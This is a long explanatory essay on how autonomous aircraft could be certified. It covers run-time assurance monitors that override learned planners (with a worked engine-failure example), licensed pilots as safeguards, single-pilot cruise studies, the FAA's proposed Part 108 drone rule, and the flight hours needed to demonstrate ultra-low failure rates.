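ASTM still lists the 2021 edition of F3269 as active, and GlobalSpec, a catalogue of engineering standards, shows no later one. It is unclear whether any aviation authority has formally accepted the standard. The FAA accepts ASTM standards one by one and sometimes changes them first. The FAA's *Part 23 Accepted Means of Compliance Based on ASTM Consensus Standards*, effective 18 November 2026, accepts a guide to electrical loads on small aeroplanes only if "must" replaces every "should". The same change would make F3269 much stricter, because ASTM uses "should" for recommendations and "shall" for requirements in F3269.

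*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) proposes Simplex as the protective layer during operation for drones and vehicles that use large language models and similar general-purpose models.

### One control cycle after the engine failure

An RTA system under F3269 consists of the unassured function and four kinds of assured component: an input manager, a safety monitor, a switch and one or more recovery functions. On the cargo aircraft, the unassured function is the learned planner. The aircraft is descending from 1,200 metres at 2.5 metres per second, and a headwind limits its ground speed to 40 metres per second. The planner is steering it towards the airport, which is out of reach. The recovery function can avoid the town and land at the airstrip, which was 9 kilometres to the side when the engine failed.

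The monitor's only rule is that the aircraft must always have enough height to reach the airstrip, plus 250 metres for the turn and the approach. As a precaution, the monitor assumes the same headwind in every direction. It runs once a second. The cycle considered here begins 123 seconds after the failure, when the aircraft has flown 4.9 kilometres towards the airport.

The input manager collects position, height, speed and wind readings and checks whether they are consistent. If the satellite position jumps 400 metres in a second while the airspeed stays at 50 metres per second, at least one reading must be wrong. Satellite receivers already make a similar check by comparing signals from more satellites than they need, and Brat and Pai (2023) regard this as a form of RTA in their NASA report, *Runtime Assurance of Aeronautical Products*. The monitor and the recovery function may use only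 data that has passed such checks or comes from an assured source. The planner may also use unassured data, such as camera images.

The planner then issues its command, which is to continue towards the airport.

The safety monitor calculates what would happen if that command went through. The aircraft is at 892 metres and the airstrip is 10.26 kilometres away. At 40 metres per second, the flight there would take 256 seconds and use 641 metres of height, so the aircraft needs 891 metres, including the margin. After one second of following the command, it would be at 890 metres but need 892, so the monitor selects the recovery function.

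The switch passes only one function's commands to the autopilot. It now disconnects the planner and connects the recovery function, which turns the aircraft towards the airstrip. The RTA system has prevented a crash short of the airport without calculating whether the aircraft could reach the airport.

ASTM distinguishes between a bound that the aircraft must never cross and the trigger threshold at which the monitor acts. Crossing the bound counts as a failure of the RTA system. The 2017 text, which appears in a marked-up comparison of the two editions, ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Flight Behavior of Unmanned Aircraft* (2021), explains how to set the distance between the threshold and the bound. That distance must allow time for the system to read the sensors, decide and start the recovery, and then for the aircraft to respond. On the cargo aircraft, each second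 of delay uses nearly 4 metres of the 250-metre margin.

Designers must also decide whether the unassured function can regain control. If the planner regained control as soon as the aircraft had a few metres to spare, it would turn towards the airport again, and the two functions could alternate all the way down. The recovery function should therefore keep control until the aircraft has landed, which the 2017 edition calls a terminal recovery. The German Aerospace Center chose a terminal recovery for a proposed cargo drone. To keep the drone from flying over a populated area, its RTA system ends the flight if it leaves its permitted area. Other recoveries are temporary, such as that of the US Air Force's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which rolls an F-16 level, pulls it up, and returns control to the pilot once the aircraft will clear the ground.

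### When several monitors trigger at once

Most aircraft need protection from more than one hazard. NASA's Expandable Variable-Autonomy Architecture (EVAA), the design that led to F3269, has separate monitors for the ground, other aircraft, obstacles and the boundaries of permitted airspace. Hook and Skoog prefer several simple monitors to one that covers every hazard, because engineers can verify simple ones more easily. But two monitors may trigger at once and call for different manoeuvres, and the aircraft can fly only one.

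EVAA resolves such conflicts by ranking the consequences. A set of "rules of behaviour" assigns a consequence to each violation a monitor predicts, and a component that Hook and Skoog call the "moral compass" selects the manoeuvre that prevents the worst consequence. The rules determine when safety comes before the mission, and when human life comes before the aircraft. A translating component turns the chosen manoeuvre into commands for an existing autopilot, so engineers don't have to build a new one. In emergencies where the aircraft has to divert or make a forced landing, a second switch selects the new route while the monitors continue to protect the aircraft.

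Suppose another aircraft crosses the cargo aircraft's path on the way to the airstrip, with the town on the left. A turn in either direction would avoid a collision. Avoiding a collision ranks above avoiding the town, so the collision monitor takes priority, and it may well command a left turn. Hobbs and colleagues describe a similar weakness in EVAA, which deals with the most critical threat first, as a human pilot would, and might cross a forbidden boundary while avoiding the ground. An integrated system would consider all the hazards together and turn right. The US Air Force has one that protects against collisions with both the ground and other aircraft, but Hobbs and colleagues note that integration greatly increases development cost and time.

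Ranking by consequence alone can also fail because it ignores timing. If the aircraft will hit a ridge in 5 seconds and another aircraft in 40, it should avoid the ridge first, even if the midair collision would kill more people. The 2017 edition of F3269 advised designers to consider how long each recovery takes as well as its outcome. The current edition requires a clear order of priority but lets the designer choose it, and Nagarajan and colleagues call for more research on the problem.

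### Switching and continuous correction

An RTA system can also adjust the unassured function's commands instead of replacing them. On each cycle it selects the permitted command closest to the function's own. Suppose a drone must not cross a fence, and its designers require that its closing speed, in metres per second, never exceed a tenth of its distance from the fence in metres. At 100 metres it may approach at 10 metres per second, and at 20 metres at only 2. If h is the distance and h′ its rate of change, the rule is h′ ≥ −0.1h. The distance then shrinks no faster than exponential decay, so it never reaches zero.

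If the planner commands 8 metres per second straight at the fence, the system leaves the command unchanged until the drone is 80 metres away, then gradually slows the drone. It does not change a command to fly along the fence. If the drone can brake at 2 metres per second squared, a switching system would allow the full 8 metres per second until the drone was just over 16 metres from the fence, then brake as hard as possible.

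Continuous correction is smoother and interferes less with the function. It also avoids rapid alternation between two controllers, which can wear out the machinery that moves the control surfaces. But it generally needs more computing power, because the system solves a small optimisation problem on every cycle. It also needs a mathematical model of how the aircraft responds to each command, and designers must show that a permitted command always exists. In the fence example, the rule never requires more than 0.8 metres per second squared of braking, which is well within the drone's ability.

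Continuous correction suits quantities such as speed and bank angle, but it cannot fix a wrong choice of landing site, because a heading halfway between the airport and the airstrip leads to neither. A cargo aircraft might use correction to keep the planner's turns gentle and switching to override its choice of site.

### The safety argument and its evidence

An authority would want the case for an RTA system to be a set of claims that it can check separately. Hook and colleagues sketched such a case for their cheap autopilot, which used the pilot as the recovery function. They argued that only the pilot could engage the autopilot, that the pilot could disengage it at any time, and that the monitor would disengage it early enough for the pilot to recover. For an aircraft with nobody on board, the main claim is that the aircraft stays within its limits whatever the planner does, and this claim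 depends on six smaller ones.

| Claim | Main evidence | Where the work falls |
|---|---|---|
| The system covers every hazard the planner could cause | Hazard assessment, and a check that a monitor and a recovery function exist for every permitted flight condition | Whole RTA system |
| Its inputs are sound | Analysis of sensor faults, and tests with false, late and missing readings | Input manager |
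| It detects danger early enough | Longest possible processing times and measured aircraft responses | Safety monitor |
| The switch works | Tests and code analysis showing that exactly one function always has control | Switch |
| Recovery is safe | Analysis or proof from every state in which the monitor may trigger, supported by flight tests | Recovery function |
| The planner cannot interfere | Separate memory, guaranteed processor time, and analysis of failures that could affect both sides | Computers, power supply and sensors |

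All six claims have to hold. To support the first, Nagarajan and colleagues start from everything the unassured function is meant to do and look for conditions that lack a monitor or a recovery function. The designers must then add what is missing or forbid the aircraft to operate in those conditions. Under the height rule, the cargo aircraft at 1,200 metres is covered only within about 15 kilometres of a suitable airstrip. Its operator would have to choose routes that stay within that distance, or fly higher.

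The claim about interference is easy to overlook because the planner could stop the monitor from working without sending a dangerous command. If both run on the same processor and the planner uses too much of its time, the monitor may not run when it needs to act. Both could also depend on the same faulty height sensor, so that the planner flies too low and the monitor calculates that the height is safe.

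When a person is the recovery function, the designers also need evidence that the person will notice the handover and have time to act. In early NASA trials, Hook and colleagues fed a small drone's autopilot unreliable position data, and a monitor handed control to a human pilot whenever the reported position jumped. The handovers were so frequent and smooth that it was sometimes unclear who was flying. The researchers concluded that the system needed a prompt and forceful alert.

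The assured components need the development level that the planner's role would otherwise require. If a wrong choice by the planner could be catastrophic, the input manager, monitor, switch and recovery function must all meet level A. Under existing practice, the planner can have a lower level but still needs some assurance. *Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems* (Fenn, Nicholson and colleagues, 2023) explains that a function inside a level A RTA system must still reach at least level C. Level C is allowed only if the designers haven't already claimed the same reduction elsewhere in the aircraft's design.

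The draft standard for trained networks, ARP6983/ED-324, goes up to level C. A developer could therefore build a network to level C and put it inside a level A RTA system, which would get around EASA's current refusal to accept machine-learned components at levels A and B. But the standard's first issue would not cover a planner trained by reinforcement learning.

Fenn and colleagues doubt that this will be straightforward. Current practice also requires the RTA system to detect every failure of the unassured function correctly in all operating conditions, and to be immune to those failures. Physical and software separation may provide the immunity, but Fenn and colleagues question whether anybody can show that a learned function has reached level C, or that a monitor will detect all its failures. Detection is easier if the monitor checks the aircraft instead of the network. The height rule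 catches any choice that would put the airstrip out of reach, including choices that nobody foresaw, but no comparable rule can detect a misjudged camera image of a field.

### NASA's recommendations

Brat and Pai wrote their recommendations, which they describe as preliminary, to help the FAA and the standards bodies develop guidance. They want an RTA system to be simpler than the function it monitors, possible to build and verify, dependable, and benign, meaning that it does only what its designers intended and does not harmfully interfere with the rest of the aircraft. An RTA system also adds hazards. For example, a mistaken intervention just above a runway could wreck an aircraft that was about to land safely.

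According to Hobbs and colleagues, the developers of Auto GCAS required the system first to do no harm, then not to interfere with the pilot, and only then to prevent collisions. This order helped the system win acceptance. It doesn't activate during landing or aerial refuelling, and the pilot can interrupt a recovery or turn the system off. A pilotless aircraft has nobody on board to cancel a mistaken recovery, so its designers have to rule out harmful interventions beforehand.

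Many of NASA's detailed recommendations correspond to the six claims. Developers should derive the monitor's rules from a safety analysis and state them precisely, in formal logic where possible. They should trace every rule to the code that implements it, and show that the recovery function works from any state in which the monitor might activate it. The conditions assumed in the monitor's design must match those in which the aircraft will operate. The system should also record data on each flight so engineers can look for early signs of trouble. Brat and Pai acknowledge gaps, especially for systems with several layers of monitors and for complicated rules about changing modes, which could defeat the protection.

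Brat and Pai disagree with ASTM about how much assurance the unassured function still needs. ASTM offers RTA as an alternative to design-time assurance, even for a component bought from the car industry or one whose source code is unavailable. Brat and Pai argue that developers who use RTA must still assure the function, because it may interact dangerously with the rest of the aircraft. They also point out that ASTM tells designers not to use RTA "as a substitute for poor complex function design", and nobody could tell whether the design was poor without some assurance work.

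Brat and Pai have the stronger position for aircraft that could kill people. The more often an RTA system intervenes, the more often safety depends on its sensors, predictions and recovery function. If the unassured function is so bad that the system intervenes on every flight rather than once a year, any hidden flaw in those parts will soon cause an accident. This weakens the claim that the unassured function need not be shown correct at all. Limiting the function during flight still keeps most of its advantage, because showing that a planner usually behaves sensibly is far easier than showing that it never makes a fatal choice.

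### What the limits leave open

RTA does not guarantee that the aircraft will complete its mission. An RTA system that landed the cargo aircraft at the nearest airstrip after every minor alarm might be very safe, but no operator would buy it. Under the 2017 edition of F3269, repeated recoveries on one flight may be a sign that the unassured function isn't working properly, and manufacturers should minimize false alarms.

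RTA also does not ensure that the planner makes good choices. In the engine-failure example, the planner spent two minutes flying towards an airport that it could not reach. The aircraft then turned for the airstrip with only its 250-metre margin left. A better planner would have turned at once, keeping nearly 400 metres more for stronger winds or a second attempt to line up, but both flights satisfy the monitor's rule.

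The rule can prevent a good choice. To land in a field, the aircraft must descend until it can no longer reach the airstrip, so the monitor would never allow a field landing while the airstrip was within reach. This protects the aircraft if the network fails to detect an obstacle in the field. But it would also stop the planner from choosing an empty field after detecting a vehicle parked across the airstrip, unless the designers had provided a second recovery function or a rule for that case.

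The limits cover only what the designers wrote into them. The height rule ensures that the aircraft can reach the airstrip, but it doesn't account for the people underneath. Until the monitor acts, the planner could fly the aircraft over the town or over empty fields, and the RTA system would not distinguish between the two routes.

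## The case for a licensed person as the final safeguard, and its limits

A human pilot flying the cargo aircraft would probably have kept away from the town without a rule requiring it. But a licensed person is a good safeguard for an autonomous aircraft only if the licence is sound evidence of judgement and the person can still use that judgement when software does most of the flying.

### What a pilot's licence certifies

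In the United States, where a pilot's licence is called a certificate, an airline captain needs at least 1,500 hours of flying experience and must pass a written test, then an oral and practical test with an examiner. A doctor examines the captain every year, or every six months from the age of 40. Captains must also have made three take-offs and landings in the previous 90 days, and their airline checks them in a simulator at least once a year.

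The requirements are lighter where a mistake would do less harm. Under the current rule for small drones (reproduced by Rupprecht Law), anyone at the controls must hold a remote pilot certificate or be directly supervised by a certificated pilot who can take over immediately. Applicants for the certificate take a knowledge test on the topics set out in the FAA's *Remote Pilot* (2021), but no flight test.

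An examiner can simulate an engine failure because engine failures are familiar, but none of these tests shows directly what a pilot would do in an emergency that nobody has imagined. Authorities infer this from the pilot's experience and from the opinion of people who have flown with them. In *Generating Certification Evidence for Autonomous Aerial Vehicles Decision-Making*, Costello and Xu describe the qualification of US naval pilots as a "trust process". During a squadron posting of about three years, a helicopter pilot completes a training syllabus, builds up flying hours and passes an oral board. The pilot becomes an aircraft commander only when the commanding officer trusts their decisions when a flight stops going to plan.

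This trust is reasonable because people carry much of their common sense from one problem to another. A pilot who has dealt sensibly with a fuel leak and a sick passenger will almost certainly see why a field full of people is a bad place to land, even if no instructor mentioned it. Nobody can yet infer from a neural network's sensible decisions on some problems that it will handle an untaught one just as well.

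### How aircraft approval depends on the pilot

Engineers rely on the pilot's competence when they assess hazards. If a failure gives the crew a clear warning and enough time, and the right response takes no exceptional skill, engineers may count on that response and put the failure in a less severe class. Under FAA guidance on autopilots, test pilots who trigger a fault in cruise wait three seconds after recognising it before they take over, to represent a pilot who wasn't expecting it. Assumptions about how pilots will respond can be wrong, as they were for the Boeing 737 MAX.

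Many design rules also mention the pilot, which makes them hard to apply when nobody is on board. *A Safety Intent-Based Application of Part 23 "Pilot" and "Flightcrew" Requirements* (Cook, Dietrich and colleagues, 2025) proposes applying the American rules for small aeroplanes to uncrewed aircraft according to each requirement's safety purpose. Several of the contributors work for companies developing such aircraft.

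According to Costello and Xu, a US Navy flight clearance certifies that a qualified pilot can safely complete the aircraft's mission. The Navy assumes a qualified person even for the MQ-8 Fire Scout, a large uncrewed helicopter whose operator programs it before the flight and remains responsible for its safe operation. Officials can therefore examine the machine and leave decisions to the pilot or operator. An autonomous aircraft makes decisions itself, and neither its approval nor anyone's qualification covers them.

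### A box within which software may decide

Costello and Xu tried to fill this gap for one task, landing a large helicopter at an unprepared site. They interviewed senior officers who qualify pilots and followed junior pilots through the process. Navy pilots judge such a site with a checklist called SWEEP (size and slope, wind, elevation, escape route and power). In the proposed system, the software may choose any site that passes the checklist. It then plans a route in and keeps checking until touchdown. If a check fails, the helicopter leaves by its escape route and starts again. If fuel runs low while it is still looking for a site, the helicopter returns home.

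The researchers wrote the checks as ten conditions and used a theorem prover, a program that verifies each step of a logical argument. They then tested the model on eleven imaginary sites, and it accepted only the one that met all ten conditions. Each of the others failed one condition. Four senior naval officers agreed that the protocol adequately represented how a qualified commander would behave in this task, provided its assumptions were valid.

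Most of the difficulty lies in those assumptions. The model treats "clear of obstructions" as simply true or false, but a pilot has to judge it by looking. Rotor wash will blow a tumbleweed out of the way, but a tall bush under the helicopter can tip the aircraft over. The proof shows that the software will reject a site it has classed as obstructed, not that it will recognise the bush as an obstruction. Costello and Xu acknowledge that the assumptions still involve judgement calls, and they present the work as a preliminary step towards formal verification.

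*Using a run time assurance approach for certifying autonomy within naval aviation* (Costello and Xu, 2023) applies the idea to aerial refuelling, using an RTA monitor to enforce the limits. A Navy tanker trails a hose with a basket, called a drogue, on the end. The receiving aircraft has to place the tip of its probe within 4 inches of the drogue's centre. Pilots need regular practice to stay good at this, and must show that they have practised recently before they cross an ocean.

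The proposed box has two parts. The aircraft's vision system may identify a drogue only inside a cylinder with a 5-foot radius that extends 10 feet ahead of and behind the drogue's expected position. This stops it from mistaking other objects, such as the tanker's exhaust nozzles, for the drogue. Once it has found the drogue, the aircraft may steer itself only while its probe tip stays inside a cone that narrows towards the drogue. If the tip leaves the cone, the monitor makes the aircraft slow down and return to a point 5 to 20 feet behind the drogue.

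As with other RTA systems, officials could approve this one without predicting each of its movements. But the paper contains no flight-test data, which is still needed to set the cone's dimensions. Costello and Xu also leave several cases for later work, including emergencies, hardware malfunctions, sensor limitations and cyberattack.

Proponents hope that experience within restricted operating limits will justify widening them, eventually to those that apply to qualified pilots. A commanding officer extends a young pilot's responsibilities in much the same way, but the officer has watched the pilot reason about many different problems. A hundred successful refuellings would give little reason to trust the same software to choose a landing site.

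### What crews contribute

Pilots' unions want automation to support a full crew and oppose using it to replace a crew member. In a paper for the assembly of the International Civil Aviation Organization, the UN's aviation agency, the pilots' federation IFALPA wrote that automation "cannot compensate for the only one remaining pilot" without compromising safety. Its concerns about flying with one pilot at the controls include workload, fatigue, security and pilot incapacitation. It also argues that one person is more likely to let a small threat develop into an error, because no colleague is there to notice the threat.

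Crews often deal with faults. In 2013 a joint working group of the FAA and the airline industry reported, based on cockpit observations of normal flights, that pilots managed an aircraft malfunction on about one flight in five. Accident statistics miss this work because investigators study every crash in which a pilot made a mistake, but hardly anyone writes a report when a crew spots a faulty gauge and lands on time. The figure doesn't measure how many accidents pilots prevent, though, because most of those malfunctions are minor and automation could handle some of them.

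The landing on the Hudson River shows more clearly what a crew can add. On 15 January 2009, US Airways flight 1549 hit a flock of geese about 860 metres above New York and lost almost all thrust in both engines. The checklist for losing both engines assumed the aircraft was at cruising height, and the crew had no time to finish it. The captain started the auxiliary generator almost at once, well before the checklist called for it. This kept the electrical systems running, and the software that protects an Airbus A320 from stalling. He decided he could not reach a runway and landed on the river about three and a half minutes after the bird strike. All 155 people on board survived.

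No airport database would have listed the Hudson as a place to land, but the American accident investigators concluded that choosing it gave the people on board the best chance of survival. When they had pilots repeat the flight in a simulator, some who turned back immediately after the bird strike reached a runway. One pilot who waited 35 seconds, to allow for recognising the problem and deciding what to do, did not. Software that immediately detected that both engines had failed might therefore have been able to return to a runway when the crew could not. Human judgement saved the flight, but it took time that an aircraft at a lower altitude might not have had.

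### Noticing the problem and taking over

Air France flight 447 shows how badly a handover from autopilot to pilots can go, even with qualified people in the cockpit. On 1 June 2009, the aircraft was cruising over the Atlantic at night with two co-pilots at the controls and the captain resting. Ice blocked its airspeed sensors and the autopilot disconnected. The false readings lasted about a minute, but the pilot flying had pulled the nose up and the aircraft stalled. The captain returned about a minute and a half after the disconnection. None of the three recognised the stall, and the aircraft hit the sea less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected. All 228 people on board died.

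The autopilot had left the crew to fly manually at high altitude with unreliable instruments, which they rarely practised. In a 2014 study, Stephen Casner of NASA and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747-400 simulator while varying the amount of automation. The pilots' hand flying and instrument reading held up fairly well, even if they seldom practised. They had more trouble with mental work that automation usually does for them but that a final safeguard must be able to do, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display and recognising a failed instrument.

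Suppose the cargo aircraft's RTA monitor alerts a remote pilot instead of starting an automatic recovery. If the pilot takes 30 seconds to understand the alert and turn the aircraft, the aircraft will use up about 110 metres of its 250-metre margin. That might be acceptable if the pilot has been following the emergency from the start, but a pilot who first learns of the trouble from the alert may need more than 30 seconds.

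Some decisions leave no time for a person to review them. TCAS, the collision-avoidance system on airliners, is designed for pilots to begin following its instructions within five seconds. Two airliners approaching head-on, each at 500 knots, get 2.6 kilometres closer in that time. The US Air Force's ground-collision system is automatic because it acts only when a pilot has almost no time left to pull up. A person can still set the rules for such systems beforehand and review what they did afterwards.

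The person with final authority can also be wrong. In July 2002, the crew of a Russian airliner over Überlingen, Germany, received a TCAS instruction to climb and an air traffic controller's instruction to descend. They followed the controller and collided with a cargo jet that was following its own TCAS instruction to descend, killing 71 people. International guidance is now that pilots should follow TCAS when it conflicts with a controller's instruction. For this one kind of decision, which is fast and well understood, aviation already gives software priority over a licensed person's instructions.

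### Single-pilot cruise

The best recent European evidence on reducing human supervision concerns a proposal by manufacturers to let one airline pilot fly alone for part of the cruise on long flights while the other sleeps. EASA calls this an extended minimum-crew operation (eMCO) and would allow it only if it were as safe as flying with two pilots. Rutten, Zon and Roelen (2025) assessed the idea for the agency in *Final Report on Risk Assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs*, using interviews, a large survey, earlier research and two simulator experiments. One used an Airbus A320 simulator to study fatigue, boredom and sleep inertia, the grogginess that follows waking. The other used an A350 simulator to study normal flying and failures.

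Pilots may already take short naps in the cockpit. European guidance limits these to 45 minutes and says the pilot should not take control for 20 minutes after waking, to allow for recovery. Under the manufacturers' proposal, one pilot would fly alone for 120 to 150 minutes at a time. Earlier research suggests that sleep inertia can last up to 35 minutes, whereas the cargo aircraft in the engine-failure example would be on the ground after eight minutes.

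In the A320 experiment, sleep inertia had no visible effect on how crews performed after an emergency interrupted the rest period. But there were few participants, and crews said they found it hard to work as a team again. One pilot had just woken up and had missed a long stretch of the flight, and the other had to explain the situation while dealing with it. The crews had been given no procedure for this briefing, so better procedures might help. In the experiments on failures, most participants had trouble keeping to the recovery period. Several considered a fixed waiting time unrealistic, especially if the person who had just woken was the captain.

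The study concluded that flying with one pilot "cannot be sufficiently demonstrated" to be as safe as flying with two in current cockpits (AIN, 2025). The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, said the finding could not be clearer, according to Flyer. EASA had already postponed its decision on reduced crews from 2027 to 2030, as Goytia (2025) reported in January in *EASA Delays Reduced-Crew Operations Decision to 2030*. A companion report, *Report on the preliminary safety risk identification for SiPOs* (Rutten, Roelen and van Droogenbroeck, 2025), examines the more ambitious idea of a single pilot for the whole flight.

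Failing to show that flying alone is equally safe does not show that it is more dangerous, so the unions go a little too far in reading this as a vindication of the two-pilot cockpit. Rutten and colleagues could not assess some of the proposed equipment because the manufacturers had not given them the details. A better cockpit, or a system like Autoland to take over from an incapacitated pilot, could change the result. But EASA puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to remove a pilot. The industry cannot yet show that an airliner can safely do without one of its pilots for two hours while that pilot sleeps, and it is much further from showing that an airliner needs no pilot at all.

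### One supervisor, many aircraft and an unreliable radio link

Much of the economic appeal of autonomous aircraft comes from having one person supervise several. If each aircraft can fly unattended for a time N and then needs attention for a time I, one person can manage at most N/I + 1 of them. With nine minutes of unattended flight and one minute of attention, the limit is ten aircraft.

The number of drones one operator can actually manage is lower, because aircraft have to wait for help. When Mary Cummings and Paul Mitchell added these waiting times to the calculation in a simulation study published in 2008, the number fell by up to 67 per cent, mainly because operators took time to realise that a drone needed them. It fell by 36 per cent even in a highly automated system where operators stepped in only for exceptions. An operator calculated to manage ten aircraft could therefore manage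 about three in the worst case and six in the highly automated system.

A supervisor's average workload also doesn't show how often several aircraft will need help at once. Suppose one person supervises 20 aircraft, and each needs three minutes of help once every ten hours. The supervisor is idle most of the time, but while one aircraft is getting help, there is nearly a one in ten chance that another will ask for it. This assumes the problems are unrelated, but a thunderstorm or a faulty software update could affect all 20 aircraft at once.

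A remote supervisor also depends on a radio link. When that link runs through a satellite in a fixed position about 36,000 kilometres above the equator, sending a command and receiving the picture that shows its effect takes about half a second, before any processing. The US Air Force has long used crews near the runway to land its larger drones by direct radio, partly because of this delay.

If the link fails, the person can do nothing. Costello and Xu explain that the Fire Scout then flies to a preplanned point and lands there without checking whether it is still clear. Suppose that the cargo aircraft's engine fails once in 100,000 flight hours and that its link is down 1 per cent of the time. If the two are unrelated, the engine will fail while the link is down about once in 10 million hours, a hundred times the rate that authorities tolerate for a catastrophic failure on a large airliner.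 An electrical fault could cause both, making the combination more likely. A remote pilot therefore reduces the amount of proof the software needs, but some is still necessary because the aircraft must be able to land acceptably by itself when the link is down.

### The FAA's proposal for drones without pilots

In August 2025 the FAA proposed to stop requiring individual pilot certificates for one large class of drone flights. Congress had directed the agency in 2024 to write the rule, known as Part 108, according to Department of Transportation material. The rule would cover drones that fly beyond the sight of the person responsible for them, on work such as package delivery, farming and surveying. They would fly no higher than 400 feet and weigh no more than 1,320 pounds (about 600 kilograms) with their load, according to the FAA's *BVLOS Fact Sheet*. They could not carry people, according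 to the law firm DLA Piper (2025). The rule would not cover the cargo aircraft in the engine-failure example, which flies at about ten times the height limit.

The operator, usually a company, would appoint an operations supervisor with overall responsibility for safety. Flight coordinators would watch the drones and intervene if necessary. Pilot Institute, a training company, compares the coordinator's job to that of a pilot in command, but neither the supervisor nor the coordinators would need an FAA certificate.

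The proposal would also limit the controls, ruling out joysticks, pedals and throttles, according to DroneXL (2025). A coordinator could use buttons or a touchscreen to order simple changes of speed, height or heading, and the software would do the flying. DroneXL also reports that an aircraft would need a coordinator only if its manufacturer's instructions required one, so some drones could fly with nobody watching. The FAA's fact sheet lists the coordinator among the positions the agency proposes to require for higher-risk operations.

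| | Airline captain | Remote pilot of a small drone today | Flight coordinator under Part 108 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FAA certificate | Yes | Yes | No |
| Knowledge | Written test | Written test | Training that the operator arranges |
| Skill | Flight test and regular simulator checks | No flight test | 5 hours' experience on the same model within 12 months |
| Medical certificate | Yes | No | No |
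| Control of the aircraft | Full | Full | Simple commands only |
| Final authority | The captain | The remote pilot | The operations supervisor |

According to DroneXL, the FAA reasons that drones have nobody on board to keep them safe and that the industry already relies more on technology than on human intervention. The agency therefore wants to move responsibility from individuals to organisations. Operators would need approval for each area where they fly, with tighter restrictions where more people live below. Larger and riskier operators would also need a safety management system and a training programme.

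Besides loosening the licensing of individuals, Part 108 would not require these drones to have a traditional airworthiness certificate. Instead, manufacturers would test them against industry standards and the FAA would accept the result. Approval would rest mainly on the operator, the manufacturer's evidence and the limits on where the drones may go. That is defensible for a light drone over farmland, but less so as weight and population density increase.

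Daleo reported that pilots' groups, including the Air Line Pilots Association and the Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association, fear the proposed rule would increase the danger to aircraft with people on board. In many places, a crewed aircraft that doesn't broadcast its position would have to give way to a drone that its pilot may be unable to see. Drone operators complained that the rule would shut out skilled human pilots, and DLA Piper (2025) reported in October that many saw the simplified controls as a ban on traditional piloting. DroneXL (2025) published a counter-proposal that would keep most of Part 108 but add a separate route for low-risk flights under a certificated pilot, flown by hand or along a simple programmed path.

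A joystick would be of little use to a coordinator who has five hours' experience and sees a delayed picture, and it might make an emergency worse. The FAA's proposal is consistent here, since it requires little piloting skill and leaves the coordinator few occasions to use it. The argument against manual control is weaker for a trained pilot inspecting a bridge with a small drone just out of sight. In that case, the counter-proposal would keep a working safeguard with little downside.

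The first comment period closed on 6 October 2025. The FAA's *Normalizing Unmanned Aircraft Systems Beyond Visual Line of Sight Operations* reopened it in January 2026 for comments on matters including how aircraft make their positions known electronically. The White House was still reviewing the rule on 3 December 2026.

### Who is responsible when software decides

If a licensed pilot flies carelessly, the FAA can suspend or revoke their certificate. This protects the public from that pilot and gives every other pilot a personal reason to be careful. Software has no such incentive. Part 108 would replace the personal incentive with what the FAA calls a corporate responsibility model, under which the operator must ensure that the flight is safe and its staff are competent.

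Suppose a delivery drone loses power, chooses a car park for its emergency landing, and injures someone there. The coordinator was watching and saw nothing unusual until the last few seconds. The supervisor had trained the coordinator properly, the company had followed the manufacturer's instructions, and the manufacturer had met the industry standard. The FAA might find nobody whose judgement was at fault, although it could still suspend the company's permission to fly, require a change to the drone, or fine the company if it had broken a rule.

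This may matter less than it seems for preventing the next accident. If the software made a bad decision, every copy would make the same one in the same situation, so correcting the design would fix the whole fleet, while retraining a pilot helps only that pilot. Operators would also have to keep a record of each flight and report unplanned landings and losses of control or communication, so investigators should have evidence to examine.

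These sanctions are cruder than those against a licensed person, however. Suspending a software version grounds every aircraft that uses it, including those of companies that did nothing wrong, and an authority may hesitate to do that on the evidence of one accident. A fine that would ruin a small operator may have little effect on a large one. ASTM's *Roles and Responsibilities for Operational Control* points out that automating operational decisions casts doubt on existing assumptions about the operator's role. Companies can accept responsibility for choices they did not make, as airlines do for their crews' mistakes, but the rules have to assign that responsibility before an accident.

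When responsibility is assigned vaguely, blame tends to fall on whoever was nearest to the failure. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. A flight coordinator with a touchscreen and several drones to watch could easily become one. The operations supervisor is in a similar position, because they have final authority over every flight but cannot practically review most of the software's decisions.

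A personal licence also gives its holder some independence. A captain who refuses to take off in bad weather can cite a legal duty, and can take the licence to another airline if the employer objects. The proposed supervisor would also have final authority, but the company alone would decide whether they were qualified, and it could replace them. The FAA could certify supervisors without requiring them to fly drones by hand. That would keep one person outside the company's full control who could stop an unsafe operation before take-off, while there is still time to consider the decision.

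## How much testing a safety claim would need

Whether an aircraft relies on proof before flight, a run-time monitor or a human supervisor, we still need to know how rarely it will fail. Measuring this by flying the aircraft and counting failures would take centuries at the low failure rates required in aviation.

Suppose dangerous failures occur independently at a constant average rate of r per hour. The chance of flying n hours without a failure is then e^(−rn). After n failure-free hours, engineers can reject with 95 per cent confidence any rate that would have made that record less than 5 per cent likely. Setting e^(−rn) = 0.05 gives rn ≈ 2.996, so the upper bound on the rate is about 3/n.

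To support a claim of one failure in a billion hours, an aircraft type needs about 3 billion failure-free hours. A thousand aircraft each flying 3,000 hours a year would take 1,000 years to complete them. A single failure during that time would raise the requirement to about 4.7 billion hours. Software that barely meets the target has only a 5 per cent chance of completing the 3 billion hours without a failure.

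A target of one failure in a billion hours is less extreme than it sounds. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, note that a system with this failure rate has about a one in ten chance of failing at least once in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years. Each aircraft may carry many such systems.

### Two papers from 1993

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993), both of NASA, examined the ways engineers had hoped to avoid such long tests. They first explained that software can have a failure rate because its inputs arrive at random from the outside world, so the failures those inputs trigger also arrive at random. They then set a target of one failure in a billion ten-hour flights, which is ten times stricter per hour than the usual figure. At that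 rate, even with 10,000 copies running side by side, engineers would wait an average of 114 years for the first failure.

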